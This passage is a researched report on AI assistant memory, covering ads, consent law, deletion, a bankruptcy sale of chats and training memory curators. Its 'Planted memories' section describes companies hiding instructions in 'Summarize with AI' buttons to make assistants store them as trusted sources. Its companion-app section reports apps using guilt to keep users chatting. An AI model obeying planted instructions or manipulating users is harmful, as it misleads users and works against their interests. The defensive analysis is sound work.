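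| Other limits | No ads in temporary chats or for under-18s; no personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland at first | Chats from WhatsApp inform ads on other Meta apps only if the user has linked the accounts |

OpenAI's rule on sensitive topics limits where an ad can appear, while Meta's limits what the company can use to choose it. If a user talks about depression in March, ChatGPT shouldn't show an ad in that chat. But OpenAI doesn't state whether it could use a memory of the depression to help select an ad in June, when the user is planning a holiday. Meta's rule covers that case if its systems recognise the March conversation as being about health.

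Neither list mentions debt or loneliness. In a workshop for *Queering the Audits* (2026), four people examined an imaginary chatbot that chose ads based on intimate conversations. They worried that it would show casino promotions to people who confided a gambling problem and predatory loans to people in debt. They hadn't observed this in a real product, but an ad system could do it without anyone planning to exploit debtors. OpenAI chooses ads partly by their "expected relevance and outcomes", and a person who is behind on rent may be especially likely to click on an ad for a loan. But OpenAI requires financial advertisers to meet strict criteria, which may keep out the worst lenders.

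An ad for hiking boots isn't manipulative just because the company remembered the user's hike. The ad is labelled, and the user may want the boots. OpenAI argues in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads can help people who are comparing options or working towards a decision. This is a reasonable case for relevant ads, but people are also easier to steer at such moments, particularly if they don't know which memory led to the ad. ChatGPT's "About this ad" option tells users why they are seeing an ad.

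Advertisers can add their own information. For *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026), the news site 404 Media bought two ads in ChatGPT. It could describe the conversations where the ads should appear and upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers to reach particular people. OpenAI requires a list to have more than 25,000 entries before an advertiser can target the people on it, which prevents a stranger from aiming an ad at one person.

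Gangwar (2026), in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*, reported that Meta would use data from other businesses to personalise its AI's answers as well as its ads. Users can turn off the personalisation but not the data collection. Meta's newer agent, Muse, can now hold spoken conversations. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse gains voice and avatars in the US*, reported that Meta didn't explain in its announcement of the feature whether the recordings have any connection to ads.

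A company that promises not to sell conversations may also share data about them in other ways. *Tracking Conversations* (Wang, 2026) found 15 chatbots that shared conversation links or chat identifiers with outside advertising, analytics or social media services. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) records that Anthropic keeps ads out of Claude, which avoids much of the conflict of interest. But a company without ads still earns more when people keep their subscriptions.

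### Companion apps

That incentive is especially strong for companion apps, whose main product is the relationship. Some users confide more in a companion that remembers them, and the more an app has recorded about when a user feels lonely, the more easily it can keep them talking. If a user has said that evenings are the hardest, the app could use that accurate memory in its own interest by asking them to stay a bit longer, or it could use it to help them by asking whether they called their sister.

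Some chatbot makers have trained directly for engagement. In 2023 Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, reported that selecting replies likely to keep people talking made conversations up to 70% longer on average. People also talk longer to a companion they enjoy, so longer chats aren't proof of manipulation. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found stronger evidence in a 2025 study of six popular companion apps. The apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something, and in experiments these tactics kept people chatting.

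Neither result isolates the effect of memory. A guilt-inducing goodbye works without memory, and it is unclear how much worse one that used personal details would be. To find out, researchers could compare the same companion with and without its memories, and measure whether users stay after they have said they want to leave.

### Planted memories

A planted memory is an entry that someone other than the user causes an assistant to store. This can happen when the assistant reads a web page, document or link that contains hidden instructions and treats them as the user's own. The entry can then affect later conversations that have nothing to do with the source.

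Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) found ordinary companies trying to use assistants' memory to promote themselves. The companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites, with hidden instructions meant to make the visitor's assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft identified more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and free tools make the technique easier to copy.

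These figures count attempts, so they don't show how many assistants stored the instructions or how many people received biased advice. But even a single stored entry could do lasting damage. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* points out that the altered recommendations could concern health, finance or security, and that the user might never learn that the assistant's memory had changed. A planted entry such as "trusts this pharmacy" is also easy to mistake for something the user said.

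By late February, Microsoft had added prompt filtering and memory controls to its Copilot assistant, according to Swipe Insight's *Microsoft blocks AI recommendation poisoning attacks targeting Copilot assistant* (2026). Users can also check their stored memories for companies they don't recognise. This is easier when the memories are kept as a list of entries than as a rewritten summary, where a planted preference may be half a sentence surrounded by genuine preferences.

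### Which defences would work?

Asking the user before storing something works best against outsiders. Someone who clicked a button to summarise a recipe would probably notice if the assistant asked, "Should I remember this cookware company as a trusted source?" Asking about every entry would be tedious, so the assistant could ask only when the information came from outside the conversation or when the entry favoured a company. It should also record where each entry came from, so that a user who approved one carelessly can trace it later. Confirmation offers little protection against the assistant or the company that runs it, because the entries they could exploit are mostly true and the user may even have asked for them, as the gambler may have done with the entry about gambling.

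Limiting what memories can be used for would constrain the company more directly. An assistant could use a memory to answer the user but not to select ads or prolong the chat. ChatGPT's separate switch for past chats and memory partly does this, but a remembered fact might still be used for ads. With personalised ads on, OpenAI can use the current chat, including personalised replies. If ChatGPT mentions a marathon from memory while answering a question about shoes, the marathon becomes part of the current chat. An effective limit would also have to cover remembered facts that appear in replies.

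The limit should apply to training too. Paid raters are harder to exploit when the model knows nothing about them, so a company could train only on ratings from chats where the model had no access to memory. This would give up some of the personalisation that makes users' ratings attractive. The model could still exploit a weakness that a user reveals in the chat itself, but it wouldn't start with a profile of that user.

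A ban on using recorded weaknesses to persuade users fits the definition of manipulation most closely. It needs an exception for purposes the user has chosen, because the gambler wants the assistant to use the entry to argue against a bet. An assistant could also use an entry about debt to leave expensive cars out of a list, but not to sell the user a loan. It could not use an entry about loneliness to keep the user online.

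Such a ban has to apply to what the assistant does. Deleting entries that sound like weaknesses can't enforce it, since Williams and colleagues' model found its targets without an explicit label. A tester could make the same request with and without a memory and see whether the assistant pushes harder for a purchase, a belief or a longer chat. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 20 of them, and their results would barely move the average. The tester should therefore write profiles of lonely, indebted and dependent users and report their results separately.

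## What counts as consent to being remembered?

A user who asks an assistant to remember their debts so that it can help with a budget hasn't agreed to let the company use that information to choose ads. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if it is informed, specific and freely given, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Consent also requires a clear action, so silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count.

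Consent to memory is informed if the user knows what the assistant will keep, including its guesses about them. It is specific if agreeing to one purpose, such as better recipes, doesn't count as agreeing to others, such as advertising. It is freely given if the user can refuse memory and still use the assistant. The right to withdraw consent has little effect unless the assistant also deletes the stored entries.

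### Four ways to ask

| Design | Informed? | Specific? | Freely given? | Easy to withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Only if the user finds the settings | No | No, the user made no choice | Yes, for someone who knows it is on |
| One opt-in | At the start, less so later | Barely | Yes, if the assistant works without it | Yes, but all at once |
| A prompt at each storage | Yes, the user sees the entry | Yes | Yes, until the user tires of answering | Yes, item by item |
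| Standing rules by category | Partly, since the user must guess what each category includes | Fairly | Yes | Yes, category by category |

Leaving a default setting unchanged is poor evidence of agreement, as the surprise of Chen and colleagues' interviewees suggests. Memory that is on by default, as Claude's is on personal plans, may still suit people who expect an assistant to take notes.

A single opt-in is a real choice, but the user makes it before knowing what they will say. Someone who turns memory on while planning meals may be discussing a divorce six months later. The feature can also change after the user opts in. People who accepted ChatGPT's list of saved facts in 2024 agreed to something different from the summary of many chats that they now get by default.

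Prompts solve both problems but interrupt people. Frazier and Joseph imagine an agent that asks after every message which facts to store, for how long and for what purposes. They expect people to give up on the agent or accept everything. A system that asked only when it had something to save would be much less tiresome. In Dash and colleagues' study, the 65 people with memory entries had about 32 each, and all of them had held at least 100 conversations, so they would have seen at most one prompt for every three conversations, on average. Asking only about special-category data would have meant two or three prompts per person over their whole history.

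These figures come from a design that wrote separate entries. Newer designs revise their topics or summaries continually, so asking users about every change would be unworkable, and standing rules suit these designs better. Frazier and Joseph suggest letting users put whole areas of life off limits, such as finance, health or intimate relationships, and FENCE's 15 categories work in a similar way. Rules still depend on a classifier that makes mistakes, and users may set them once and forget them.

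In the most workable design, the user turns memory on and sets rules for ordinary subjects, and the assistant asks before saving anything sensitive. If the company later changes what memory draws on or what it is used for, it should ask the user to opt in again.

### Lawful without consent

Under the GDPR, a company can process personal data without consent if it has another legal ground, and three of these matter for memory. The processing may be necessary for a contract with the user, or to comply with a legal obligation. The company may also have a legitimate interest that the user's rights don't outweigh, in which case the user can object.

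A company that turns memory on by default in the EU needs a legal ground other than consent, such as contract or legitimate interest. The contract argument is hard to make for a general assistant that also works with memory off. It is stronger for a companion app, where being remembered is much of what the user came for. Legitimate interest is more flexible, but the company itself has to weigh its interests against the user's, at least at first. On either ground, memory can be lawful even if the user never agreed to it.

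For special-category data, the company needs one of the exceptions in Article 9 as well as an ordinary ground, and for an assistant the obvious exception is explicit consent. A person who describes a diagnosis to get advice has agreed, at most, to let the assistant use it for that advice. A general setting called "personalisation" is also a doubtful basis for keeping it. Anthropic's separate opt-in for sensitive topics comes closer to explicit consent, but such consent must be specific, and the opt-in covers health, religion and politics together.

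Two further rules apply whatever the legal ground. Purpose limitation requires a company to collect data for stated purposes and not reuse it for incompatible ones. Data minimisation allows it to keep only what those purposes require. Both are hard to apply to memory, which is meant to help with requests nobody has made yet. If the stated purpose is "to make future answers more helpful", almost any fact could be necessary, so minimisation excludes very little. A narrower purpose, such as "to plan your meals", would rule out keeping a record of the user's debts.

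Regulators have noticed the problem but haven't settled it, so a company designing a consumer memory feature still has to work out much of the answer itself. In a January 2026 report on AI agents, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warned that personal assistants may gather a great deal of information in one place, and that open-ended tasks make it tempting to define purposes too broadly, according to techUK's *New ICO Tech Futures report on agentic AI opportunities and considerations*. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the report is explicitly not formal guidance. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, went further a month later with *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), 71 pages of guidelines that relate GDPR duties to the features of agents, including memory. But the guidelines are an introduction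 for organisations that deploy agents, and they don't assess whether any particular use complies with the law.

Users in the EU also have the right to ask a company for a copy of the data it has stored about them, as Dash and colleagues' participants did, and in many cases to have that data erased. Loomba and Leong note that the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and up to date, and gives users the right to have mistakes corrected. If an assistant wrongly records that a user has outgrown a gluten allergy, the error is therefore a legal problem as well as a danger to the user.

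California's privacy law, the CCPA, depends much less on consent. A business can generally collect personal information after giving notice, and consumers can then opt out of its sale. A business usually doesn't have to ask before using sensitive information either, but consumers can tell it to limit that use. Collection must still be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose, much as in Europe.

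Californians also have rights to see, correct and delete their information. Loomba and Leong point out that the CCPA treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. But its right to deletion covers information the business collected from the consumer, which may not include the business's own conclusions. If an assistant guessed that a Californian was pregnant, she could ask to see or correct the entry, but might have a weaker claim to have it deleted than a user in Paris.

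### What should "forget this" cover?

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT about a secret job search and later asks it to forget. According to OpenAI, deleting the chat does not delete a memory saved from it, or vice versa. A user who deletes only one may reasonably believe the record of the job search is gone.

| Where the job search may remain | What a request to forget should do |
|---|---|
| The memory entry | Delete it at once |
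| The source chat | Ask whether to delete the chat, or keep it and stop memory drawing on that passage |
| A profile or summary | Rewrite it without the job search, along with any conclusion that depended on it |
| Backups | Let them expire by a published date, and repeat the deletion if the company restores one |
| A trained model | Keep the text out of future training, and tell the user that existing models may retain traces |

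Users should be able to choose whether to delete the chat a memory came from, because it may contain something they want to keep, such as a finished CV. But if they keep the chat, the system can pick up the deleted fact from it again. OpenAI warns that when someone turns memory off and later on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats still in their history. A system can prevent this by marking the passage so that it isn't used to create memories. It shouldn't store an instruction such as "never mention the job search", because that would preserve the fact the user wanted removed.

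Deleting data from backups takes longer because companies design backups to survive changes to the live system. California's regulations let a business delay deletion until it restores or next uses the backup. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. A short published limit is reasonable, provided the company uses the logs for nothing else.

Trained models are the hardest case, and Frazier and Joseph doubt that users can trust a promise to remove memories from every backup and training set without enforceable duties. The safest approach is to keep memories out of training unless the user has separately agreed to that use. It is easier to test whether a deletion has worked on the live system, and an audit can measure how much still leaks.

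### When a court orders a company to keep chats

A court can also override a promise to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and many business customers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, but not Enterprise or Edu accounts. OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat within 30 days, but while the order lasted it had to keep those chats in a separate store. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), only a small legal and security team could open that store.

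OpenAI argued that the order conflicted with the GDPR. According to Dataconomy, a judge rejected the argument and pointed out that the company's terms let it keep data to meet legal requirements. That clause, which few users will have read, therefore counted for more than their decision to delete their data.

OpenAI's general duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue preserving chats from accounts linked to any of dozens of listed websites, wherever the chats came from.

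After OpenAI lost an appeal to the district judge, the publishers separately obtained a sample of 20 million chats, down from the 1.4 billion that OpenAI says the Times first demanded. The chats dated from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it removed or masked personal details and limited what the Times could copy. Masking names may not hide the identity of someone who has described their job, town and marriage in a single conversation.

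OpenAI calls these demands an invasion of privacy, but it is also the defendant, and courts have good reason to stop a defendant from deleting possible evidence. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence (Stanciuc, 2026, *News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case*). The copyright case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

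A company can't promise that a court will never demand its users' data. It can warn users of this when it asks permission, and tell them promptly if a court order suspends deletion. It can also store less data. The May order applied to data that OpenAI already generated and would otherwise have deleted, so text that a company never keeps on its servers is much harder for a court to reach.

### Children who grow up

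Consent also has to come from the right person. In the United States, a company needs a parent's verified permission before it can share the personal information of a child under 13. Under the GDPR, when an online service relies on consent, a parent has to give or authorise it for anyone under 16, though each country can set a lower age, down to 13.

Parents can manage supported memory controls on a linked teen account in ChatGPT. Letting a parent switch memory off is a sensible protection, since a 14-year-old may not foresee what years of stored chats could reveal. But letting a parent read the entries could put a teenager in danger, because they might have asked about their sexuality or about a parent who hits them. Parents should be able to limit what an assistant keeps but not read it, and teenagers should be able to delete entries without asking a parent.

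A parent's permission should expire when the user turns 18. The assistant should then show the user what it has stored and ask whether to keep any of it. If the user doesn't answer, it should delete the old entries, because the user never agreed to them as an adult. The GDPR already gives people a specific right to erase data that online services collected from them as children.

### Moving a profile to another company

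Users who move memories from one assistant to another agree to the transfer, but they may not know what those memories contain. Google's demonstration of its import tool shows a "User Onboarding Memory Log" that the user can add to Gemini with one click. Gaertner observes that a system, not a person, put this text together from remarks made over months of chats. It reflects the system's interpretation of what the user meant.

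The new company may also have different rules. Someone who let one assistant remember their depression because the service had no ads might not want an ad-supported rival to have that entry. An entry's meaning can also change when it moves. In an example from Frazier and Joseph, one agent's note that a user likes emails that get to the point quickly becomes "ignores email niceties" in another agent's memory. They also worry that an employer's confidential information could be transferred along with a user's personal preferences.

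Moving to another assistant should still be easy. People are less likely to leave a company they distrust if they have to start again from nothing, so portability helps keep consent freely given. Companies could argue that they own the inferences they draw from a user's data, and the GDPR's right to portability probably supports them in part, because it covers the data a person has provided but not those inferences. Even so, users should get both, since they need to see the inferences to correct them.

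A good import would list the entries and leave sensitive ones out until the user selects them. It would also record which assistant each entry came from, so that an assistant's guess isn't mistaken for something the user said. Because an import only copies the text, the old assistant should offer to delete its version.

### Selling the company

Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its privacy policy had told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The company argued that the policy still allowed it to transfer users' data along with the business, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

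In November, Character.AI signed a $10 million contract with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed days earlier. Under the terms described in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), the court would have to approve moving the chats without anyone's further consent. Character.AI's privacy promises would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no promises about what it would do afterwards.

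Forty-two attorneys general objected to a plan to auction off Character.AI users' private chats. The sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters posing as therapists. The data also included IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged. The attorneys general complained that the buyer wouldn't have to honour deletion requests and could pass the data on without telling anyone. They wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. Character.AI had ended open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025 (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*), so it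 still held the records of many children who could no longer use the service.

The court has since ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to a press release from North Carolina's attorney general quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Character.ai said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the sale would not include under-18 accounts or their data. The judge has yet to approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

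Character.AI says this isn't a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will run the same service and users will keep their characters and chat histories. That is a fair point about people who still use the service. Many would be upset to lose a companion they had talked to for years, and deleting everything would take that companion away without asking them. Leaving out under-18 accounts also meets one of the main objections, though the sale could still include the account of a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 when signing up.

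But roughly 19 million US accounts remain, and some of their owners may have stopped using the service long ago. They trusted a company that promised not to sell their information, and their silence now doesn't show that they trust its buyer. The court could require Character.AI to write to every user before the sale closes, with a simple way to delete their data. It could also bind the buyer to the old privacy policy. The buyer could then ask active users for consent when they next log in. It should keep everyone else's chats locked for a fixed period, perhaps six months, and then delete them. This would lower the sale price and leave less for creditors, but the chats' resale value never mattered much to the people who wrote them.

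## Can a model be trained to curate memory well?

Once a user has agreed to be remembered, a language model usually curates the memory. It reads each new remark and decides whether to add an entry, update one, delete one or change nothing. In most systems, it follows written instructions, such as Langdock's criteria for what to save. A company can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon, and anyone can check them if the company publishes them.

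But models often apply such instructions badly. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang et al., 2025) describes a man called Andrew who adopts a dog named Buddy and later a second dog named Scout. An untrained model treated this as a contradiction, deleted Buddy and stored only Scout. In another case, the store recorded that a woman called Joanna was allergic to most reptiles and to animals with fur. When she mentioned being allergic to turtles and cockroaches, the model replaced the old entry with one listing only the new allergies, so an assistant using it might have suggested she get a cat.

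Longer instructions can prevent some of these mistakes. But *Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2025) points out that writing instructions for every situation is hard, and that complicated ones may confuse small models.

### Learning from later questions

Researchers could instead train a model on examples of good decisions, but labelling every decision in a long conversation is impractical. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring the results of the model's own attempts. In Memory-R1, a round of training works like this:

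1. The model receives a new piece of information, such as Scout's adoption, and the related entries already in the store.
2. It makes several attempts at the decision. One might update Buddy's entry and another might delete it.
3. A second model, which doesn't change during this stage, uses each resulting store to answer a question such as "How many dogs does Andrew have?"
4. An attempt scores 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one, and 0 otherwise.
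5. Training makes the decisions that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

In the most successful version, the size of each adjustment depends on

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the attempt's score, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same decision. If one attempt in four succeeds, A is about 1.7 for the success and −0.6 for each failure. If all four attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

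Yan and colleagues trained on only 152 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark about long conversations, and tested on 1,307 others. They also trained the answering model to pick out the useful entries. The table shows the percentage of answers that another model judged correct, for two small base models.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, which follows written instructions | 45.7% | 53.3% |
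| Training to imitate GPT-5's decisions and answers | 58.8% | 61.1% |
| Memory-R1, earlier algorithm (PPO) | 57.5% | 59.5% |
| Memory-R1, comparing attempts as above (GRPO) | 62.7% | 61.5% |

Both kinds of training beat written instructions, but with Qwen, reinforcement learning did little better than imitation. With Llama, training the answering model raised the score from 47.8% to 62.7%, so much of the improvement came from using the stored entries better rather than from better curation. The trained curator still made mistakes. It kept the record of Joanna's fur allergy, but its new entry wrongly listed cockroaches as reptiles.

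Mem-α uses a more elaborate store, with a short summary, a list of facts and a list of dated events. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 562 examples, with a reward that had four parts:

- the share of later questions answered correctly
- the share of storage commands that ran without error
- a small bonus for keeping the store short
- another model's judgement of whether each entry was valid

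The average score rose from 0.389 to 0.642, compared with 0.517 for the untrained GPT-4.1-mini using the same store. Leaving out the validity check reduced the average to 0.543. Wang and colleagues trained the model on texts of at most 30,000 tokens, but it also worked on texts of more than 400,000.

The trained model also stored about twice as much text as the untrained one, an average of 7,900 tokens instead of 3,900. The bonus for brevity was too small to prevent this. It was at most 0.05, so a model that stored a whole conversation lost no more reward than one that got one question in 20 wrong. When Wang and colleagues made the bonus eight times larger, the store shrank to 3,600 tokens, but the score fell to 0.509.

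Most of the training material was impersonal, including encyclopedia passages, medical abstracts and book summaries. Wang and colleagues also left out cases where new information contradicts old, because they found no realistic tests for them. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the model would handle a change in a user's habits, such as a vegetarian starting to eat fish.

### Stronger systems in 2026

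*CMI-Mem* (2026), which was trained on conversations from a different benchmark, scored 72.1% on LoCoMo, compared with 62.7% for a version of Memory-R1. In *Uni-Mem*, Xia, Tang and colleagues (2026) reached 88.8%. They list Memory-R1 at 61.5%, but that figure comes from another paper's testing procedure. Memory-R1's successor, Memory-R2, is a fairer comparison because they retested it themselves, and it scored 77.9%.

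Uni-Mem trains one model both to store entries and to search for them. If an answer is wrong, the fact may be missing from the store, or the search may have failed to find it. To tell these apart, Xia and colleagues alternate between two kinds of training. When they train storage, they skip the search and give the answering model the entries made from the relevant parts of the conversation. When they train search, every attempt uses the same store, and the model loses credit for a wrong answer only if the store contained enough to answer correctly. The method requires labels showing which part of the conversation answers each question, and real chats don't have them.

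Reinforcement learning may not be necessary for good results. *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) found that hand-designed memory systems consistently answered questions about long conversations better than three systems trained with reinforcement learning, including Memory-R1. It did not compare them with Uni-Mem, which appeared a month later.

### Learning what each user needs

These systems apply the same policy to everyone. *Personalize-then-Store* (Kim et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks for recipes as part of a long project but makes only one-off travel enquiries. Bob is planning a honeymoon, so his travel enquiries are part of a long project and his recipe requests are one-offs. A system with limited space should store Alice's recipe chats and Bob's travel chats.

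In and colleagues built a benchmark of 20 invented users, each with an average of 54 conversations over 17 months. They tested a gate that decides, after each conversation, whether it belongs to a long-running project. If it doesn't, the system stores nothing from it. They then measured how much of the time each needed fact stayed in a store limited to 200 entries. A gate that was always correct raised the score of Mem0, a memory system, from 52% to 62%. The gain was largest when the store was smallest.

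Real gates hardly helped. Despite the paper's title, In and colleagues prompted existing models rather than training one for the task. The best gate kept a running list of each user's projects. With GPT-5 mini, it missed only 2% of the conversations worth storing but let through 65% of the one-off ones, and retention improved only slightly. Two simpler gates did worse than no gate. The best gate also failed when a project ended and the user went back to asking occasional questions on the same subject, because it kept assigning those questions to the old project.

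Even a perfect gate would filter information only by whether it will be needed again, so it would let through a long series of chats about depression for the same reason as Bob's honeymoon plans.

### What a reward for correct answers leaves out

*From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), a survey of memory methods, also notes that training rewards usually depend only on final answers, so they don't directly limit harm to users' privacy. It lists adding penalties for such harm to the reward as an open problem.

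Suppose an assistant could store the fact that a user was once treated for addiction. Over the next 100 tasks, the entry would turn two wrong answers into right ones, and the assistant would misuse it five times, for example by mentioning it to a landlord. If only correct answers count, keeping the entry earns two extra points, so training favours keeping it. With a penalty of λ points for each misuse, the gain from keeping it is

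2 − 5λ

This is negative when λ is above 0.4. Training therefore favours leaving the fact out if each misuse is penalised by more than 0.4 of the reward for a correct answer.

A memory of a peanut allergy that helps ten times and is misused once is worth keeping at any penalty below 10. A penalty of 1 would therefore remove the memory of the addiction but keep the one of the allergy.

The number of misuses also depends on how discreet the assistant is. If it learned not to tell landlords about the addiction and misused the entry only once in 100 tasks, deletion would be better only if the penalty exceeded 2. A company that trains curation before discretion might therefore teach the model to discard facts that a more discreet assistant could use safely. But discretion doesn't protect the entry from a thief who copies the memory store.

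Some researchers already account for other drawbacks of memory. *CoReMem* (2026) trains coding agents by running sessions with and without a memory and comparing their average rewards. A memory scores higher if it saves the agent steps and lower if it adds them. A company could measure misuse with the same comparison, but counting an agent's steps is much easier than deciding whether a disclosure was wrong.

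### Who should set the penalty?

The company training the model would set the penalty by default. It has a reason to set it too low, because others bear most of the harm. A regulator could require companies to publish the penalty and could set a minimum for special-category data.

Users should be able to raise the penalty, since one person may speak openly about a past addiction while another could lose a job over it. This would be hard to offer if the company trained the model with a single penalty. The company could instead train with several penalties and tell the model which one applies to each user, though the model might not follow the setting reliably.

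A penalty also isn't suitable for everything, because a fact that is useful enough will always be worth storing despite it. If an assistant should never store passport numbers, a fixed filter is safer than a high penalty.

Someone also has to label the misuse. Users can report it, but they may never see what an agent wrote to their landlord. Paid reviewers could read real chats, but that would expose the same private information to more people. Models can label far more cases, though *BenchPreS* found them inconsistent when the right answer depends on context. *MemPrivacy* (2026) trained a model to mark private passages, first on 26,000 examples and then with reinforcement learning on 1,000 more. Such a model can recognise that addiction treatment is private, but misuse also depends on who receives the information and why.

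Labelling mistakes change the right penalty. If the labeller catches only half of the five misuses, the penalty has to exceed 0.8 to have the same effect. But a higher penalty also makes false alarms more harmful. If the labeller wrongly flags four harmless uses of an allergy entry that helps ten times and is never misused, a penalty above 2.5 would teach the model to forget the allergy. When a user has explicitly asked the assistant to remember an allergy, that request should override whatever the model has learned.

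### Training for discretion

Researchers have made more progress in training models to be discreet with facts they already have. One existing method uses a simple reward, much like the one above: the share of needed facts that a message includes, minus the share of forbidden facts. *It Takes Two* compares this method with its own, called SELFCI. SELFCI kept the violation score on CIMemories below 5%, compared with about 26% for the untrained model and about 21% for reinforcement learning with the simple reward.

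SELFCI starts with invented tasks that label each fact as permitted or forbidden in the message. The model explains why each permitted fact is needed and why each forbidden one should stay out. Two copies of the model then act as teachers, one reading the explanations for including facts and the other reading those for withholding them. The model being trained sees neither set, but learns to write what both teachers would consider likely. This gives it guidance on every word, whereas the simple reward gives one score for a whole message. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much each teacher counts.

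SELFCI seems to avoid violations by withholding facts selectively, rather than by saying very little. On separate test tasks, the score for withholding forbidden facts rose from 58% to 85%, while the score for including needed ones fell only from 66% to 64%. The improvement was smaller on PrivacyLens, a test of agents that use software tools, where the leakage rate fell from 57% to 47%. The low violation score on CIMemories therefore doesn't mean that the model withholds private information reliably in every setting.

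All of these figures come from one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The training also relied on clear labels, which real situations often lack. The tests covered only the model's final responses, so they don't show whether the model would write something private into its own memory.

Training can also make a model too reluctant to use what it remembers. *MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about health, coding and general matters. Each remembered statement had a label for whether the model should ignore it, give it limited weight or let it decide part of the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the nine models in the main comparison, followed every label in only 28% of its answers. Common training methods often reduced overuse of memory but increased underuse, or the reverse.

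Cao and colleagues' method checks how removing a statement would change the likelihood of each word in the answer, then directs the reward or penalty to the words most affected. It raised Qwen3-8B's share of fully correct answers from 15% to 68%, compared with 52% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Like SELFCI, it worked better than giving the whole answer a single score. But most of the statements the model was supposed to ignore were distractions the researchers had added, so the test measures relevance more than privacy.

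### How discretion gets lost

Later training can weaken a model's discretion, even if the training data contains nothing harmful. *Privacy Collapse* used 3,000 invented requests to an office assistant and had GPT-4o mini write two equally useful responses to each. In one response, the assistant asked permission before looking through the user's emails or files, and in the other it looked without asking, which was acceptable for an assistant in that job.

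Models trained on the second kind of response became much less discreet in unrelated situations. Their accuracy fell by an average of 70% on PrivacyLens and 15% on CIMemories, relative to before training. Models trained on the cautious responses lost less than 1.5%. Training on other kinds of data also lowered accuracy, as the table shows for GPT-4o mini.

| Training data | Relative fall in accuracy on PrivacyLens |
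|---|---|
| Office assistant that doesn't ask permission | 98.1% |
| Emotional conversations with added personal details | 33.3% |
| Emotional conversations | 24.3% |
| Computer code that prints its internal values | 20.2% |
| Customer support | 17.1% |

Training on school mathematics had almost no effect. The most damaging emotional conversations tended to be those in which people described their feelings at length and the assistant responded with empathy. A company that wants a warmer assistant might choose this kind of data and not notice the damage, because the models trained on emotional conversations and customer support still did about as well on standard tests of safety and common sense.

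Two simple measures helped. Removing the worst tenth of the emotional conversations reduced the loss from 24.3% to 14.9%. Replacing half of the office assistant's responses with cautious ones reduced the loss from 98.1% to 65%, which is still severe.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, so reinforcement learning might not have the same effect. The discretion that SELFCI teaches might also not survive later training for helpfulness. Until someone tests this, a company should include examples of discretion in every round of training and measure privacy again afterwards.

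### Harm that comes months later

A model may make hundreds of storage decisions before anyone asks a question that depends on one of them. *Mem-T* describes this as a problem of working out which decisions deserve credit, since most stored entries are irrelevant to most questions. *Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026) explains why a single final score is a weak guide to the value of any one decision. If 200 decisions affect the score independently and equally, each accounts for only 0.5% of the score's variation, and the rest is noise from the other 199.

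Researchers have found several ways to give earlier or more precise feedback. *Fine-Mem* (2026) asks questions about each part of a conversation, so that each storage step gets its own reward. *Mem-T* (2026) credits entries that later contributed to a correct answer. *Hindsight Memory-PRM* deletes an entry and asks the question again to see whether the answer changes.

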